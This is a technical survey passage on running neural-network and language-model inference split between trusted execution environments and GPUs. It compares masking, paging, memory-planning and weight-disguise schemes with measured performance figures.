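Slalom protects the user's input from the machine that runs the GPU, but it does not protect the weights, because the GPU needs them to multiply. This suits a cloud service that owns its model and has users who want privacy. A company that ships its model to a customer's device needs to hide the weights from the customer, and Zhang and colleagues leave Slalom out of their security comparison because it cannot do this. To hide a model, designers have to combine masking with another technique, such as disguising the weights, as ShadowNet does, or using public weights, as TEESlice does.

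### Where TEESlice spends its time

TEESlice's private branch is a set of small layers called slices. The enclave runs them along with the public network's non-linear steps, and the GPU runs the public linear layers on masked activations. Zhang and colleagues measured its speed on their desktop for three original networks, each trained on four sets of images. The figures are images per second:

| Original network | Whole network in the enclave | TEESlice | Unprotected on the GPU |
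|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 41–86 | 495 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 47–65 | 289 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 42–73 | 103 |

Every version of TEESlice exceeded the 30 images per second that a real-time service needs. The gain of 27 to 47 times for VGG16 overstates the benefit of splitting. TEESlice always used ResNet18 as its public network, so the VGG16 row compares a large network in an enclave with a smaller one that is split. The ResNet18 row is a fairer test, with a gain of roughly 6 to 8.5 times.

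Zhang and colleagues divide the inference time as follows:

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Private slices in the enclave | 40.5% |
| Data transfer between enclave and GPU | 35.6% |
| Non-linear steps in the enclave | 21.0% |
| Public layers on the GPU | 2.8% |

Masking has no separate entry, so its additions and subtractions must be included in one of the others. The share for non-linear steps looks high compared with the 1.5% that Tramèr and Boneh reported for VGG16 on a CPU. These steps account for more of the total when a GPU runs the linear layers in almost no time.

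At 41 to 86 images per second, each image takes 12 to 24 milliseconds. If the shares hold for all the networks, data transfer takes about 4 to 9 milliseconds of that. A hundred empty SGX calls take about 0.35 milliseconds even with a cold cache, and ResNet18 has only about twenty linear layers, so moving the data takes well over ten times as long as switching. But if transfers took no time, throughput would rise by only about 55%, and the enclave's work would then set the limit.

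### Masking a language model

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) applied additive masking to two language models with 3 and 4 billion weights, using a TDX virtual machine and an unprotected GPU. As in Slalom, the masking is meant to hide the user's prompt from a provider that already has the weights. For each offloaded multiplication, the TEE performs one vector addition and one subtraction at run time. It also computes the non-linear steps, including softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions.

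Replacing Slalom's integer masks with random floating-point noise avoids rounding the model and converting between number formats. This method was nearly twice as fast as running everything in the TEE, and at most 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to the same models. These gains are small compared with the GPU's speed advantage over the TEE, which was 10 to 27 times for answers of up to 800 tokens.

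Floating-point noise also gives a weaker guarantee. Very large noise would cause rounding errors when the TEE subtracts it, so its size must be limited. Batan Arachchige and colleagues use differential privacy to set the noise according to how much one token could change the data. Their guarantee covers a single transfer, but the system sends masked data for every offloaded step, layer and generated token. Noise that covered all these transfers would be too large, so they rely partly on tests in which an attacker failed to reconstruct prompts.

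The throughput figures for Slalom and TEESlice leave out the time to prepare *rW*, and that time becomes a serious problem for larger language models. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) timed this step for one matrix in each layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The matrix takes 224 MB when stored as four-byte integers. Multiplying a fresh mask by it took over 70 milliseconds per layer in an SGX enclave, or more than 2 seconds per token across 32 layers. For a 128-token prompt, the time to first token was 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with masks precomputed in the enclave and reused. Saini and colleagues found that reusing precomputed masks weakens the protection, so the 3.61-second figure does not describe a fully protected system.

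An enclave could prepare single-use masks while idle. The stored values for this one matrix would take a manageable 0.5 MB or so per token. But at 70 milliseconds per layer, the enclave could prepare masks for only about 1,600 tokens in an idle hour. The enclave code ran on a single thread, so using more cores would raise that number.

### Attention and long prompts

Attention produces much more data than the hidden-size formula gives. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head compares tokens with one another. This produces a table of scores with a row and a column for every token, so doubling the prompt length quadruples the table's size. For a 6,000-token prompt, each table has 36 million scores and takes 72 MB at two bytes per score. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 32 heads per layer, so the tables for one layer take 2.3 GB, compared with 49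 MB for the layer's ordinary activations.

If the TEE keeps every non-linear step, the GPU has to send it these tables of attention scores. The TEE then applies softmax and returns the results for the next multiplication. Chen and colleagues found that, for attention alone, this could be slower than running everything in the TEE. Softmax is also slow in the TEE because it needs an exponential for every score.

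The VeriAttn system lets the GPU compute the exponentials too. The large table then crosses only once, into the TEE, which checks the GPU's work instead of repeating it. For a 6,000-token prompt on a 14-billion-parameter model, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds to recompute the scores and exponentials. VeriAttn also divides the work into blocks, so the TEE can check one while the GPU computes another and a third crosses the bus. At that prompt length, across four models, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times as fast as ordinary splitting, and 3.14 to 5.19 times as fast as running everything in the TEE.

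When the model writes a long answer, the key-value cache may outgrow the GPU's memory, and the overflow stays in the TEE. Copying the overflow to the GPU for every new token takes longer than doing the arithmetic on it. VeriAttn therefore processes part of the overflow in the TEE and sends only the rest to the GPU. Sending 40 to 60% of the overflow usually worked best, and made attention up to about 1.7 times faster than sending everything.

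VeriAttn guarantees that the GPU's answers are correct, but it keeps nothing secret from the GPU. Chen and colleagues consider secrecy hard to add, because existing masks can be removed after a single multiplication but not after a chain that includes non-linear steps. VeriAttn's speed is therefore not evidence of how fast a design that hides the weights or activations could be.

### When the GPU is protected as well

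Recent data-centre GPUs have their own protected mode. Data moving between a confidential virtual machine and such a GPU needs no mask, because the processor encrypts it and the GPU decrypts it. The data still passes through shared memory, and the encryption adds delay.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured this path on an Nvidia B300. Matrix multiplication on the GPU ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but the transfer rate from the virtual machine fell from 55 to 11 GB per second. Protection also stopped copies from overlapping. Issuing small copies on sixteen parallel queues cut the time for each from 17 to 13 microseconds without protection, but with protection each took about 40 microseconds regardless of the number of queues. Opening more contexts, which are separate workspaces on the GPU, recovered 60 to 70% of the normal transfer rate, but creating eight of them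 took 5.2 seconds.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured transfer rates for different sizes on the related B200. Dividing size by rate gives the time for one copy:

| Size of copy | Rate | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs |
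| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7.0 ms |

Up to about 64 KB, the size of a copy makes almost no difference to how long it takes. Preparing the encryption accounts for 3 to 6 microseconds of each small copy. The total copy times agree fairly well with Yin and Wang's 40 microseconds. Yin and Wang also report a much higher figure, about 330 microseconds of preparation per transfer, which they link to calls in a working language-model server. Those calls also allocate memory, so the figure seems to cover more than the copy.

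The two papers also differ on how much throughput a whole service loses. Yin and Wang report a loss of 13 to 27%, while Asad and Grunseid report 1 to 3% for a well-configured system and 30 to 40% for a standard one. Much of the difference comes from how the software sends commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a test that sent about 181 commands per token step, the step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, the step took 4% longer than without protection. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of their loss by changing one setting so that the server stopped trying to overlap its copies.

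Splitting a network across this path would add the fixed time at every partition point. One token's activations in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up 8 KB, so a hundred separate copies would take more than 3 milliseconds, while copying the same total amount of data at once would take little more than 0.1 milliseconds.

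## Fitting the shielded part into secure memory

Secure paging (*P* in the cost equation) can slow a network far more than its crossings do. Most measurements of it come from running whole networks inside an SGX enclave, but the same paging occurs when a shielded part is too large for secure memory.

### How secure paging works

First-generation SGX processors reserve up to 128 MB of memory when the machine starts. Part of this holds the records the processor uses to check the rest. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Vessels*, put the space left for enclaves at about 93 MB, or 23,936 pages of 4 KB.

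Intel engineers describe the paging procedure in Chakrabarti, Leslie-Hurd and colleagues (2017), *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Architecture for Oversubscription of Secure Memory*. The operating system decides which page to move out, although the enclave does not trust it. The processor does the encryption and checking, so the operating system can neither read the page nor change it unnoticed. When the enclave page cache is full, a missing page causes these steps:

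1. The enclave's program uses an address whose page is not in secure memory. The processor raises a page fault and leaves the enclave, and the operating system takes over.
2. The operating system picks a page to evict and removes it from the program's address map.
3. It marks that page as blocked, so the processor stops creating new address translations for it.
4. Other cores may still hold old translations. The operating system interrupts the enclave's threads on those cores to flush them, and the processor tracks whether any remain.
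5. The processor encrypts the page and writes it to ordinary memory.
6. The processor loads the missing page into the free space, decrypts it and checks its contents. The page must also have the same address, permissions and enclave as when it left, and it must be the latest version, so nobody can substitute an old copy.
7. The program re-enters the enclave and repeats the access that failed.

In *Characterizing AI Model Inference Applications Running in the SGX Environment*, Jing, Bao and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 200 cycles to access a page in the cache and 40,000 to access one that is missing. Kim and colleagues put the upper limit higher, at hundreds of thousands of cycles per swap.

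Even rare page faults therefore slow programs considerably. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2025) simulated seven general-purpose programs on a first-generation SGX machine. Checking the integrity of data already in secure memory lowered average performance by 17%. Page faults alone lowered it by 82%, although only about 0.02% of instructions caused one.

### Reading VGG16 through a full page cache

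VGG16's 550 MB of weights fill about 134,000 pages, nearly six times as many as the enclave page cache can hold. The Linux driver for SGX evicts roughly the least recently used page, which works badly for a program that reads a long list in the same order every time. By the time the enclave returns to the first layer for a new image, it has read more than 100,000 other pages, and the driver has evicted the first layer's pages. Every page is therefore missing when the enclave needs it, even though the cache could hold a sixth of them.

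**134,000 pages × 40,000 cycles = 5.4 billion cycles**

At 3.7 GHz, that adds about 1.45 seconds per image.

*Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* measures VGG16's largest fully connected layer separately, which provides a good check on the figure of 40,000 cycles per eviction. The layer has 392 MB of weights and caused about 101,000 evictions, one for each page. At that rate, the evictions should take 1.09 seconds at the processor's base speed of 3.7 GHz, and the measured loading time was 1.102 seconds. The processor can run faster than its base speed, so the true number of cycles per page may be somewhat higher.

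For a whole network, the estimate can be far too low. When Kim and colleagues ran VGG16 with Darknet, a simple neural network program, the time per image rose from 7.43 seconds outside the enclave to 117.79 seconds inside. They counted 3.76 million page swaps, 28 times as many as a single pass over the weights requires. If each swap took 40,000 cycles on their 3.4 GHz processor, swapping would account for about 44 of the 110 extra seconds. Loading files and slower computation inside the enclave also added time.

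Most of the additional swaps come from the way Darknet computes convolutions. Darknet copies the values in every window position into one large table, a step called im2col, to compute the whole layer as a single matrix multiplication. With a 3 × 3 window, most numbers appear in nine windows, so the table is about nine times as large as the layer's input. For VGG16's second convolution, it takes up 116 MB. Darknet then computes the output one channel at a time and reads the entire table for each. The table fills about 28,000 pages and the layer has 64 output channels, so if the table does not fit in secure memory, the layer requires 1.8 million page loads.

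*Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference* reports a closely matching count of about 1.86 million evictions for this layer, whether the enclave had 28, 56 or 112 MB of secure memory. With 168 MB the table fitted, and the count fell to about 30,000. The layer's running time fell from 6.15 seconds with 112 MB to 0.75 seconds with 168 MB, although the larger enclave also had twice as many processor cores. Adding a little secure memory may therefore have no effect unless it makes room for the largest buffer, in which case the effect may be very large.

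Better software brings the slowdown closer to the estimate. Lutsch and colleagues used an Intel library to run VGG19, a slightly larger relative of VGG16, on the same model of first-generation processor. Inference took 2.56 seconds, nearly five times as long as outside the enclave, so SGX added about 2 seconds. One pass over VGG19's weights would account for about 1.5 seconds of that.

The access patterns recorded by Jing and colleagues also suggest that convolutions can run without heavy paging. In three convolutional networks, the program usually touched fewer than 16,384 other pages before returning to the same one, and they estimate that the cache holds about 25,000 pages. Paging is harder to reduce in fully connected layers because they use each weight only once per input.

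### Reusing buffers

Darknet allocates memory buffers for every layer at the start and frees them only when the network has finished. Kim and colleagues found that most of these buffers serve only one or two layers but take up secure memory for the whole run. Their system, Vessels, plans memory use in advance. It can do this because a network's structure fixes the sizes of the buffers and the order in which layers use them.

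Vessels works out how long each buffer must stay in memory. A layer's weights are needed only while that layer runs, and its output only until the last layer that reads it has finished. Vessels then assigns the buffers to positions in one shared pool, so that later layers overwrite data that is no longer needed. The enclave loads each layer's weights from an encrypted model file just before using them. This requires an extra ocall per layer, but the ocalls take less time than the paging they prevent.

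Seven of the nine networks tested stopped paging altogether. AlexNet's peak memory fell from 274 to 29 MB, and its running time fell from 21.56 to 1.29 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds outside the enclave. VGG16 improved less, taking 50.12 seconds, and its peak memory fell from 1,121 to 156 MB, still above the limit. Its remaining 1.86 million swaps match the count for the second convolution alone, and Kim and colleagues confirm that a convolution buffer of over 100 MB remained outside the shared pool.

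Saving memory also helps when several enclaves share a machine. In a 100-minute test with eight enclaves, Vessels' memory planning let the machine answer 131% more requests on average. Limiting the number of enclaves to suit the available memory raised the gain to 195%.

Replacing Intel's paging with a faster version is less effective. Kim and colleagues tested Eleos, which swaps pages without leaving the enclave. Each swap was three to four times faster, but Eleos had to translate an address for every number in a large array, and it made over a hundred times as many swaps. Inference took more than 15 times as long as with Intel's paging.

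### Dividing the convolutions

A program can shrink the im2col table by building and multiplying one part of it at a time. Lee, Lin and colleagues divide the input by channel in *Occlumency*. The enclave builds the table for some of the channels, multiplies it by the matching weights, adds the result to the output and reuses the space for the next channels. Occlumency keeps doubling the number of parts until each table takes less than 32 MB.

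The whole output has to stay in memory during this process, because every group of input channels contributes to all of it. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference* introduces another method, y-plane partitioning, which divides the image into horizontal strips. A y-plane is one row of the image across all channels. With a 3 × 3 window, three input rows are enough to compute one output row, so the enclave can finish one strip of output before starting the next. But computing each strip requires all of the layer's weights.

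The best method therefore depends on the layer. Strips work better for early convolutions, which have large outputs and few weights, while division by channel works better for later ones, which have small outputs and many weights. In an enlarged VGG16 that took 450 × 450 images, strips caused up to 58 times fewer evictions in the early layers, and division by channel caused up to four times fewer in the late ones. To avoid thrashing, the network needed 68 MB of secure memory with strips alone and 50 MB with division by channel alone, but only 28 MB when each layer used the better method.

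For the ordinary VGG16, dividing the second convolution into strips cut its time in a 28 MB enclave from 17.9 to 0.4 seconds. The undivided layer took 0.55 seconds outside the enclave, so the divided version was faster even with SGX protection. This makes the reported overhead for the whole network look smaller, because the unprotected version used for comparison did not use strips.

### Loading fewer bytes of weights

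Once the convolutions fit in secure memory, most of the remaining delay comes from bringing weights into the enclave. Occlumency avoids secure paging by keeping the weights unencrypted in ordinary memory and copying each layer into the enclave when it is needed. One thread copies the weights, a second checks that nobody has altered them, and a third runs the network. Running the threads in parallel reduced total time by 17.5% on average.

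Lee and colleagues tested eight networks. Before these changes, inference in the enclave was 6.4 times slower than outside it. Afterwards, it took 72% longer than outside on average, ranging from 22% longer for GoogLeNet to up to 113% for networks with large fully connected layers. The check uses a fast hash function that does not resist deliberate forgery. A stronger one would probably take longer.

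Occlumency protects the user's data but not the model, because anyone who controls the machine can read the weights in ordinary memory. Lee and colleagues assume that the model is public. If it is private, they suggest loading all of it into the enclave and accepting the paging, so their 72% overhead does not apply to that case.

Storing the weights in less space reduces the delay and keeps them secret. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference* halves their size by storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32, with no loss of accuracy. In a 28 MB enclave, this cut the time for VGG16's largest layer from 0.99 to 0.54 seconds. Stronger compression reduced evictions to about 16% of their original number, but time fell only to about 41% of the original because the processor also had to decompress the weights. Accuracy dropped from 70.4% to 70.2% when the weights were compressed to 5/32 of their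 size, and to 26.7% at 2/32.

The table shows how much slower each system ran inside an enclave than the same network did on an unprotected CPU:

| Method | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused buffers (Vessels) | AlexNet | 20.9× | 1.3× |
| Reused buffers (Vessels) | VGG16 | 15.9× | 6.7× |
| Divided convolutions, public weights loaded by layer (Occlumency) | Average of eight | 6.4× | 1.7× |
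| Strips and smaller weights, 28 MB and one core | VGG16 | 26.7× | 1.09× |
| Strips and smaller weights, 168 MB and eight cores | VGG16 | 5.4× | 2.06× |

The larger enclave was about twice as fast as the smaller one, at 1.67 seconds against 3.47. It appears worse in the last two rows because the unprotected network gained more from the additional cores. Loading weights gained less because two threads were enough to reach the maximum paging speed with 16-bit weights, and six were enough with compressed ones.

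None of this makes up for the lack of an accelerator. Lee and colleagues found that an unprotected Nvidia P100 GPU was still about 18 times faster than Occlumency for GoogLeNet and the ResNets, and about 125 times faster for AlexNet and the VGG networks.

### Running the model in pieces

A program can also cut the whole network into pieces that fit and run them in turn. *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis) does this for models whose weights must stay secret. It estimates how much memory each operation needs, then works backwards from the end of the network and starts a new piece whenever the total would exceed the limit. Each operation that slows down at least twelvefold in SGX gets its own piece. The server stores the pieces encrypted on disk. For each request, it loads each piece into the enclave in turn, decrypts and runs it, and passes the activations to the next.

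The software needed to run the model takes up 59 MB, which leaves only about 41 MB for each piece. The size of the model file is a poor guide to how many pieces it needs:

| Network | File size | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 4.8 MB | 3 |
| DenseNet121 | 31 MB | 31 |
| Inception V3 | 91 MB | 23 |
| EfficientNet V2 | 451 MB | 77 |

DenseNet121 needs more pieces than Inception V3, although its file is a third of the size, because its operations need more working memory.

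Cutting the model into pieces made DenseNet121 1.46 times faster and EfficientNet V2 4.04 times faster than loading the entire model from disk for every request, but barely helped the two smallest networks. For the large networks, requests that reloaded the whole model took 3.84 to 6.2 times as long as requests to a model kept loaded in the enclave, including paging. Running these networks in pieces was only 2.64 to 4.04 times faster than reloading them, so a server that uses one model constantly would probably do better to keep it loaded. The method suits a machine that holds many models and uses each occasionally. It does little for an operation that is too large for secure memory on its own.

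Li, Li and Gao (2023), in *Secure MLaaS with Temper*, avoid reloading by spreading the model over enclaves on several machines. Each enclave keeps its own layers loaded and sends only activations to the next. This saves time because a layer's activations are usually much smaller than its weights. VGG16's largest layer has 392 MB of weights, but its input is only 25,088 numbers, or about 0.1 MB. Temper takes about 17 milliseconds to encrypt, send and decrypt each megabyte over a 1-gigabit network. The layer is too large for one enclave and must be split across at least five. Sending the input to all five would take under 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 seconds to page in the weights.

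Temper sometimes allows a piece of the model to exceed secure memory, because a little paging can take less time than another network transfer. Li and colleagues time each layer with and without paging, then search for the division with the lowest total computing and network time. On average, Temper took 2.1 times as long as unprotected inference on one machine. Li and colleagues had only four machines, so for models that needed more, they ran groups of enclaves one after another and combined the times. The approach works in a data centre, but not for a company that ships its model to a single device.

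### TrustZone's fixed regions

TrustZone has no equivalent of SGX's paging instructions. On phones and similar devices, the manufacturer usually sets the size of secure memory in the startup software, and it stays fixed until the device restarts. The hardware controller that separates the worlds stores only a few address ranges, so each secure region has to be one unbroken block of physical memory. A large free block is hard to find once the device is running, because ordinary programs have scattered their data throughout memory. Reserving the block at startup is easy, but then ordinary apps can't use that memory even when no protected model is running.

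Manufacturers tend to keep the secure region small, typically 10 to 32 MB. Some recent systems allocate gigabytes of secure memory on demand, but this requires changing the device's system software.

VGG16's last three layers are fully connected, with 392, 64 and 16 MB of weights at four bytes each. In a 32 MB secure region, a designer could shield only the final layer. Storing each weight in one byte would shrink the last two layers to about 20 MB together, leaving some space for activations and code, but the first of the three would still need 98 MB. These memory limits are one reason designs such as DarkneTZ shield only the end of a network and others add a small private branch.

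A shielded part larger than the secure region has to be loaded in pieces. The same methods of division work here, and Kim and colleagues mention earlier work that split large matrices for TrustZone on embedded devices. A single y-plane in VGG16 takes up at most a few hundred kilobytes, so even the early convolutions could run within 10 MB. The weights are a bigger problem because they must stay encrypted in ordinary memory, and software in the secure world has to decrypt them each time they are loaded. With 10 MB pieces, VGG16 would need 55 loads per image. Switching between worlds would take under 9 milliseconds at the Raspberry Pi's 157 microseconds per round trip, but decrypting the weights would take 0.55 seconds even at 1 GB per second.

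### Microcontrollers

Microcontrollers have much less secure memory, only tens of kilobytes. Even the smallest network in Lutsch and colleagues' tests would need about 79 KB for its weights if each took one byte.

The inference engine also has to fit in secure memory. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) warn in *VECODI* that a flaw in the engine could expose the chip's encryption keys or its update system, which are often in the same secure world. They therefore keep all the inference code and the model out of the secure world.

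VECODI creates a third environment between the secure and normal worlds. It uses normal-world memory, but the secure world prevents ordinary software from reading or changing it. This is possible because secure software on these chips can reassign memory between the worlds while the device is running. The third environment cannot access the secure world, so a fault in the inference code does not spread there. It can also reuse code already in the normal world, which avoids storing a second copy.

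On an STM32 development board, VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds to inference, or 0.07%, which implies a total of about 1.2 seconds. It also reduced the code that the secure world must trust by 95.64% compared with earlier designs. The small overhead makes splitting hard to justify on such chips, unless the designer wants the weights to stay secret even if the inference code has a fault.

### What newer processors changed

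In 2019, Lee and colleagues thought that Intel might raise the 128 MB limit on enclave memory to perhaps 256 MB, but not much higher. Intel's newer server processors allow up to 512 GB per socket, enough for more than 400 copies of VGG16 even at the 1.1 GB that each copy used before Vessels reduced its memory use.

Lutsch and colleagues compared the two generations of SGX. VGG19 needed 1.4 GB, and its nearly fivefold slowdown on the older machine almost disappeared on the newer one. Their simplified AlexNet fitted in the secure memory of both machines, and its overhead fell from about 10% to 3%. SGX still slowed programs that used both of the server's processors. With 32 threads across the two processors, VGG19 ran 17 times faster than with one thread, compared with 24.9 times outside the enclave. Lutsch and colleagues suspect that encrypting traffic between the processors accounts for some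 of this difference.

Intel gave up some protection to reach this size. First-generation SGX keeps a counter for each block of memory that increases whenever the block changes. A tree of checks covers all the counters, so the processor can detect if someone puts back an old value. According to Sunny and colleagues, the counters for 512 GB would need more than 8 GB, and a taller tree would need more memory reads per check. Server SGX leaves out the tree. It still encrypts memory, but someone with physical access can replace a block and its check value with an earlier pair, and the processor will accept them. Sunny and colleagues propose a design that restores this protection for 512 GB, but they have tested it only in simulation.

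Intel dropped SGX from its client processors after the tenth generation, but much of the research still uses the older processors. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis ran InferONNX on a seventh-generation Core i7, and Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on an eighth-generation one.

These results come from machines unlike those a company would ship to today. New consumer PCs have no SGX enclave to hold the shielded part, and phones with TrustZone have a fixed region of secure memory instead of slow paging. Servers still have SGX, but splitting helps less there than the older comparisons suggest. A split version of VGG19 that ran five times as fast as the paging enclave would only have matched the unprotected CPU. A second-generation enclave nearly reaches that speed without splitting.

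## Splitting language models that write one token at a time

An image classifier runs its layers once per picture, but a language model runs all its layers again for every token it writes. A design that crosses between the two worlds at every layer therefore repeats those crossings each time. The first pass, called prefill, processes the whole prompt at once. Each later pass, called decoding, processes only the newest token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the key-value cache. Prefill therefore makes few crossings with a lot of data in each, while decoding makes many crossings with very little.

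### Counting the crossings

Consider a model with 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and two bytes per number, which is roughly the shape of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. In the split that Zhou and colleagues describe, normalisation, softmax and activation functions stay in the TEE and the multiplications by weights go to the accelerator. Suppose each layer has four offloaded steps:

1. The accelerator multiplies the hidden vector by the query, key and value matrices, which all take the same input.
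2. After attention, it multiplies the combined output of the attention heads by another matrix.
3. In the feed-forward block, it multiplies by two matrices that widen the vector.
4. It multiplies by a last matrix that narrows the vector again.

**32 layers × 4 offloaded steps = 128 round trips per token**

A 200-token answer therefore takes 25,600 round trips. An image classifier like ResNet18, with about twenty linear layers, needs about twenty per picture.

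Suppose, for simplicity, that each step sends out one 8 KB hidden vector and brings one back. Each token then needs 256 copies, totaling 2.1 MB. (Llama 3 would move about twice as much because its feed-forward block is wider.) A 512-token prompt also needs 256 copies, but each is 4.2 MB, so the total is 1.07 GB.

Earlier measurements supply most of the times. An SGX round trip takes 2.2 microseconds, a small copy to an unprotected GPU took Yin and Wang 17 microseconds, and large copies run at about 10 GB per second. Assume also that starting each step on the GPU takes 5 microseconds. These figures come from different machines, so the totals are only a rough guide:

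| Added time | One generated token | 512-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| World switches, 128 × 2.2 µs | 0.28 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Starting work on the GPU, 128 × 5 µs | 0.64 ms | 0.64 ms |
| Fixed time for copies, 256 × 17 µs | 4.4 ms | 4.4 ms |
| Moving the bytes at 10 GB/s | 0.21 ms | 107 ms |
| Total | 5.5 ms | 113 ms |

In decoding, the fixed time for copies makes up about 80% of the total. Storing activations in one byte instead of two would save only 0.1 milliseconds per token, while halving the number of round trips would save more than 2.5 milliseconds. For the prompt, however, moving the bytes takes 95% of the added time, so storing activations in fewer bytes would help a great deal, while reducing round trips would hardly help.

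Splitting adds an average of 0.22 milliseconds per token across the 512-token prompt, a twenty-fifth of what it adds per generated token. But the GPU processes prompt tokens much faster. To generate one token, it must read all 16 GB of weights, which takes 16 milliseconds at 1 TB per second, so splitting adds about a third. A GPU that does 50 trillion multiplications per second needs about 82 milliseconds for the whole prompt, and splitting would more than double that unless the copies overlap with computation.

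The decoding estimate depends heavily on the fixed time per copy. Nayan and colleagues measured less than 0.01 milliseconds to send a tensor (a block of numbers) from the enclave to the GPU, but 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to bring one from the GPU to the CPU. At that rate, the 128 return copies alone would take 26 to 38 milliseconds per token, longer than the GPU spends computing. The measured return time may include waiting for the GPU to finish.

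On TrustZone, switching between worlds is the larger problem. At 106 to 157 microseconds per OP-TEE call, 128 round trips take 14 to 20 milliseconds. This delay is less noticeable on small devices because they generate tokens slowly. If a board reads its memory at 20 GB per second, reading 8 GB of one-byte weights takes 0.4 seconds per token, so 20 milliseconds of switching adds only 5%.

A server can spread the fixed times over several users by batching their prompts, so that each round trip carries a token for every user, but a phone with one user usually can't. The alternative is to cross the boundary between worlds less often. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues attribute the high overhead of schemes with strong guarantees to frequent TEE interactions. *Amulet* passes only the input and the final result across the boundary.

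### Memory that grows with the text

The key-value cache holds a key and a value for every token in every layer. For the example model,

**2 × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 0.5 MB per token**

Llama 3 shares keys and values among several attention heads, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter. Without sharing, the keys and values alone would fill the 93 MB that first-generation SGX leaves for enclaves after about 180 tokens, and a 32 MB TrustZone region after about 60.

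An SGX enclave would then start paging, and attention reads the whole cache for every new token. After 512 tokens, the cache fills 65,536 pages. Paging them all in at 40,000 cycles per page and 3.7 GHz would take 0.7 seconds per token, more than a hundred times the 5.5 milliseconds that the crossings add.

A designer who only wants to hide the weights may be able to leave the cache in the normal world. Zhou and colleagues report that recent systems offload attention's token-to-token multiplications as well as the weight matrices. A designer who wants to protect prompts cannot leave the cache there, because someone who can read it may be able to reconstruct the prompt (*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, 2026).

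Single-use masks for activations also need more memory as the text gets longer. Batan Arachchige and colleagues store theirs in a "noise bank", along with the corrections that undo them. Their 3-billion-weight Llama model has 28 layers, and in each layer the two widening matrices produce 8,192 numbers each. The final layer produces a score for each of 128,256 possible tokens. The corrections for these outputs alone total about 587,000 numbers per generated token, or 2.3 MB at four bytes each. An 800-token answer would use 1.9 GB of the bank, and a batch of fifteen such answers would use 28 GB.

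Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that the bank can outgrow the machine's memory. They suggest keeping it encrypted on disk, much as Slalom can, but the machine would then have to read and decrypt a few megabytes from disk for every token.

### Hiding the weights

To hide the weights *W* from the accelerator, the secure world adds a table of secret numbers, *R*, and gives the accelerator the sum. For an input *x*, the accelerator returns *x*(*W* + *R*), and the secure world subtracts *xR* to recover *xW*. Because *xR* depends on the input, the secure world has to compute it during inference, for every token. When masks hide activations instead, the secure world can prepare the correction before the input arrives.

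If every entry of *R* is an independent random number, computing *xR* takes as many multiplications as computing *xW*, so offloading the layer saves no computation. *R* also takes up as much memory as the weights. Xiong, Sun and colleagues estimate in *LoRO* that the masks for a 7-billion-weight model take up several gigabytes, while secure memory on the devices they target is typically capped at 128 MB.

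Practical designs use disguises that take less work to undo. Zhou and colleagues give general formulas for the main types, which come to the following for one token and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

| Disguise | Work in the secure world | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full random mask | Multiply by every entry of the mask | 16.8 million |
| Sparse mask on 1% of the weights | Multiply by the non-zero entries | 168,000 |
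| Low-rank mask, rank 8 | Multiply by two narrow tables | 65,536 |
| Each column multiplied by a secret number | Divide each output by its number | 4,096 |
| Columns in a secret order | Put the outputs back in order | Copying only |

A low-rank mask changes every weight but requires few secret numbers. In the simplest case, each row and each column has one secret number, and the mask at any position is the product of its row's number and its column's number. This way, 8,192 numbers can produce a table of 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 mask is the sum of eight such tables.

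LoRO uses low-rank masks and reuses a few sets of secret numbers across all layers. According to Xiong and colleagues, this cuts the secure memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes, which avoids paging. In tests on SGX and TrustZone, inference took on average 1.49 times as long as it did without protection, compared with 112 times when the whole model ran in the TEE. The model needs no retraining and loses no accuracy.

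The low overhead seems plausible, since the worked example gave an increase of about a third for the crossings alone. The protection turned out to be weaker than Xiong and colleagues thought. They had found that stolen copies were no more accurate than copies made from the model's answers alone. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that an attacker could extract high-quality copies from LoRO and from two other recent designs, ArrowCloak and TSQP. The weakness is in the low-computation disguises these designs use, whether alone or combined. Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises that stopped their attack on average, in models of up to 1.5 billion weights, but they do not claim that these would resist an attack designed to defeat them.

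Changing the disguise regularly is another common defence, but it adds transfer time. If a change replaces all the disguised weights, updating a 7-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight means sending 14 GB to the accelerator. At 10 GB per second, that takes 1.4 seconds, as long as the crossings for about 250 tokens in the worked example.

SecureInfer also protects the weights. Nayan and colleagues tested it on the four-layer Llama 2 described earlier, with a 300-token input, a 50-token answer and an Nvidia RTX 4090:

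| Where the model ran | Time to first token | Time between tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU only | 57 ms | 57 ms | 2.87 s |
| CPU only | 469 ms | 447 ms | 22.39 s |
| Enclave only | 564 ms | 553 ms | 27.68 s |
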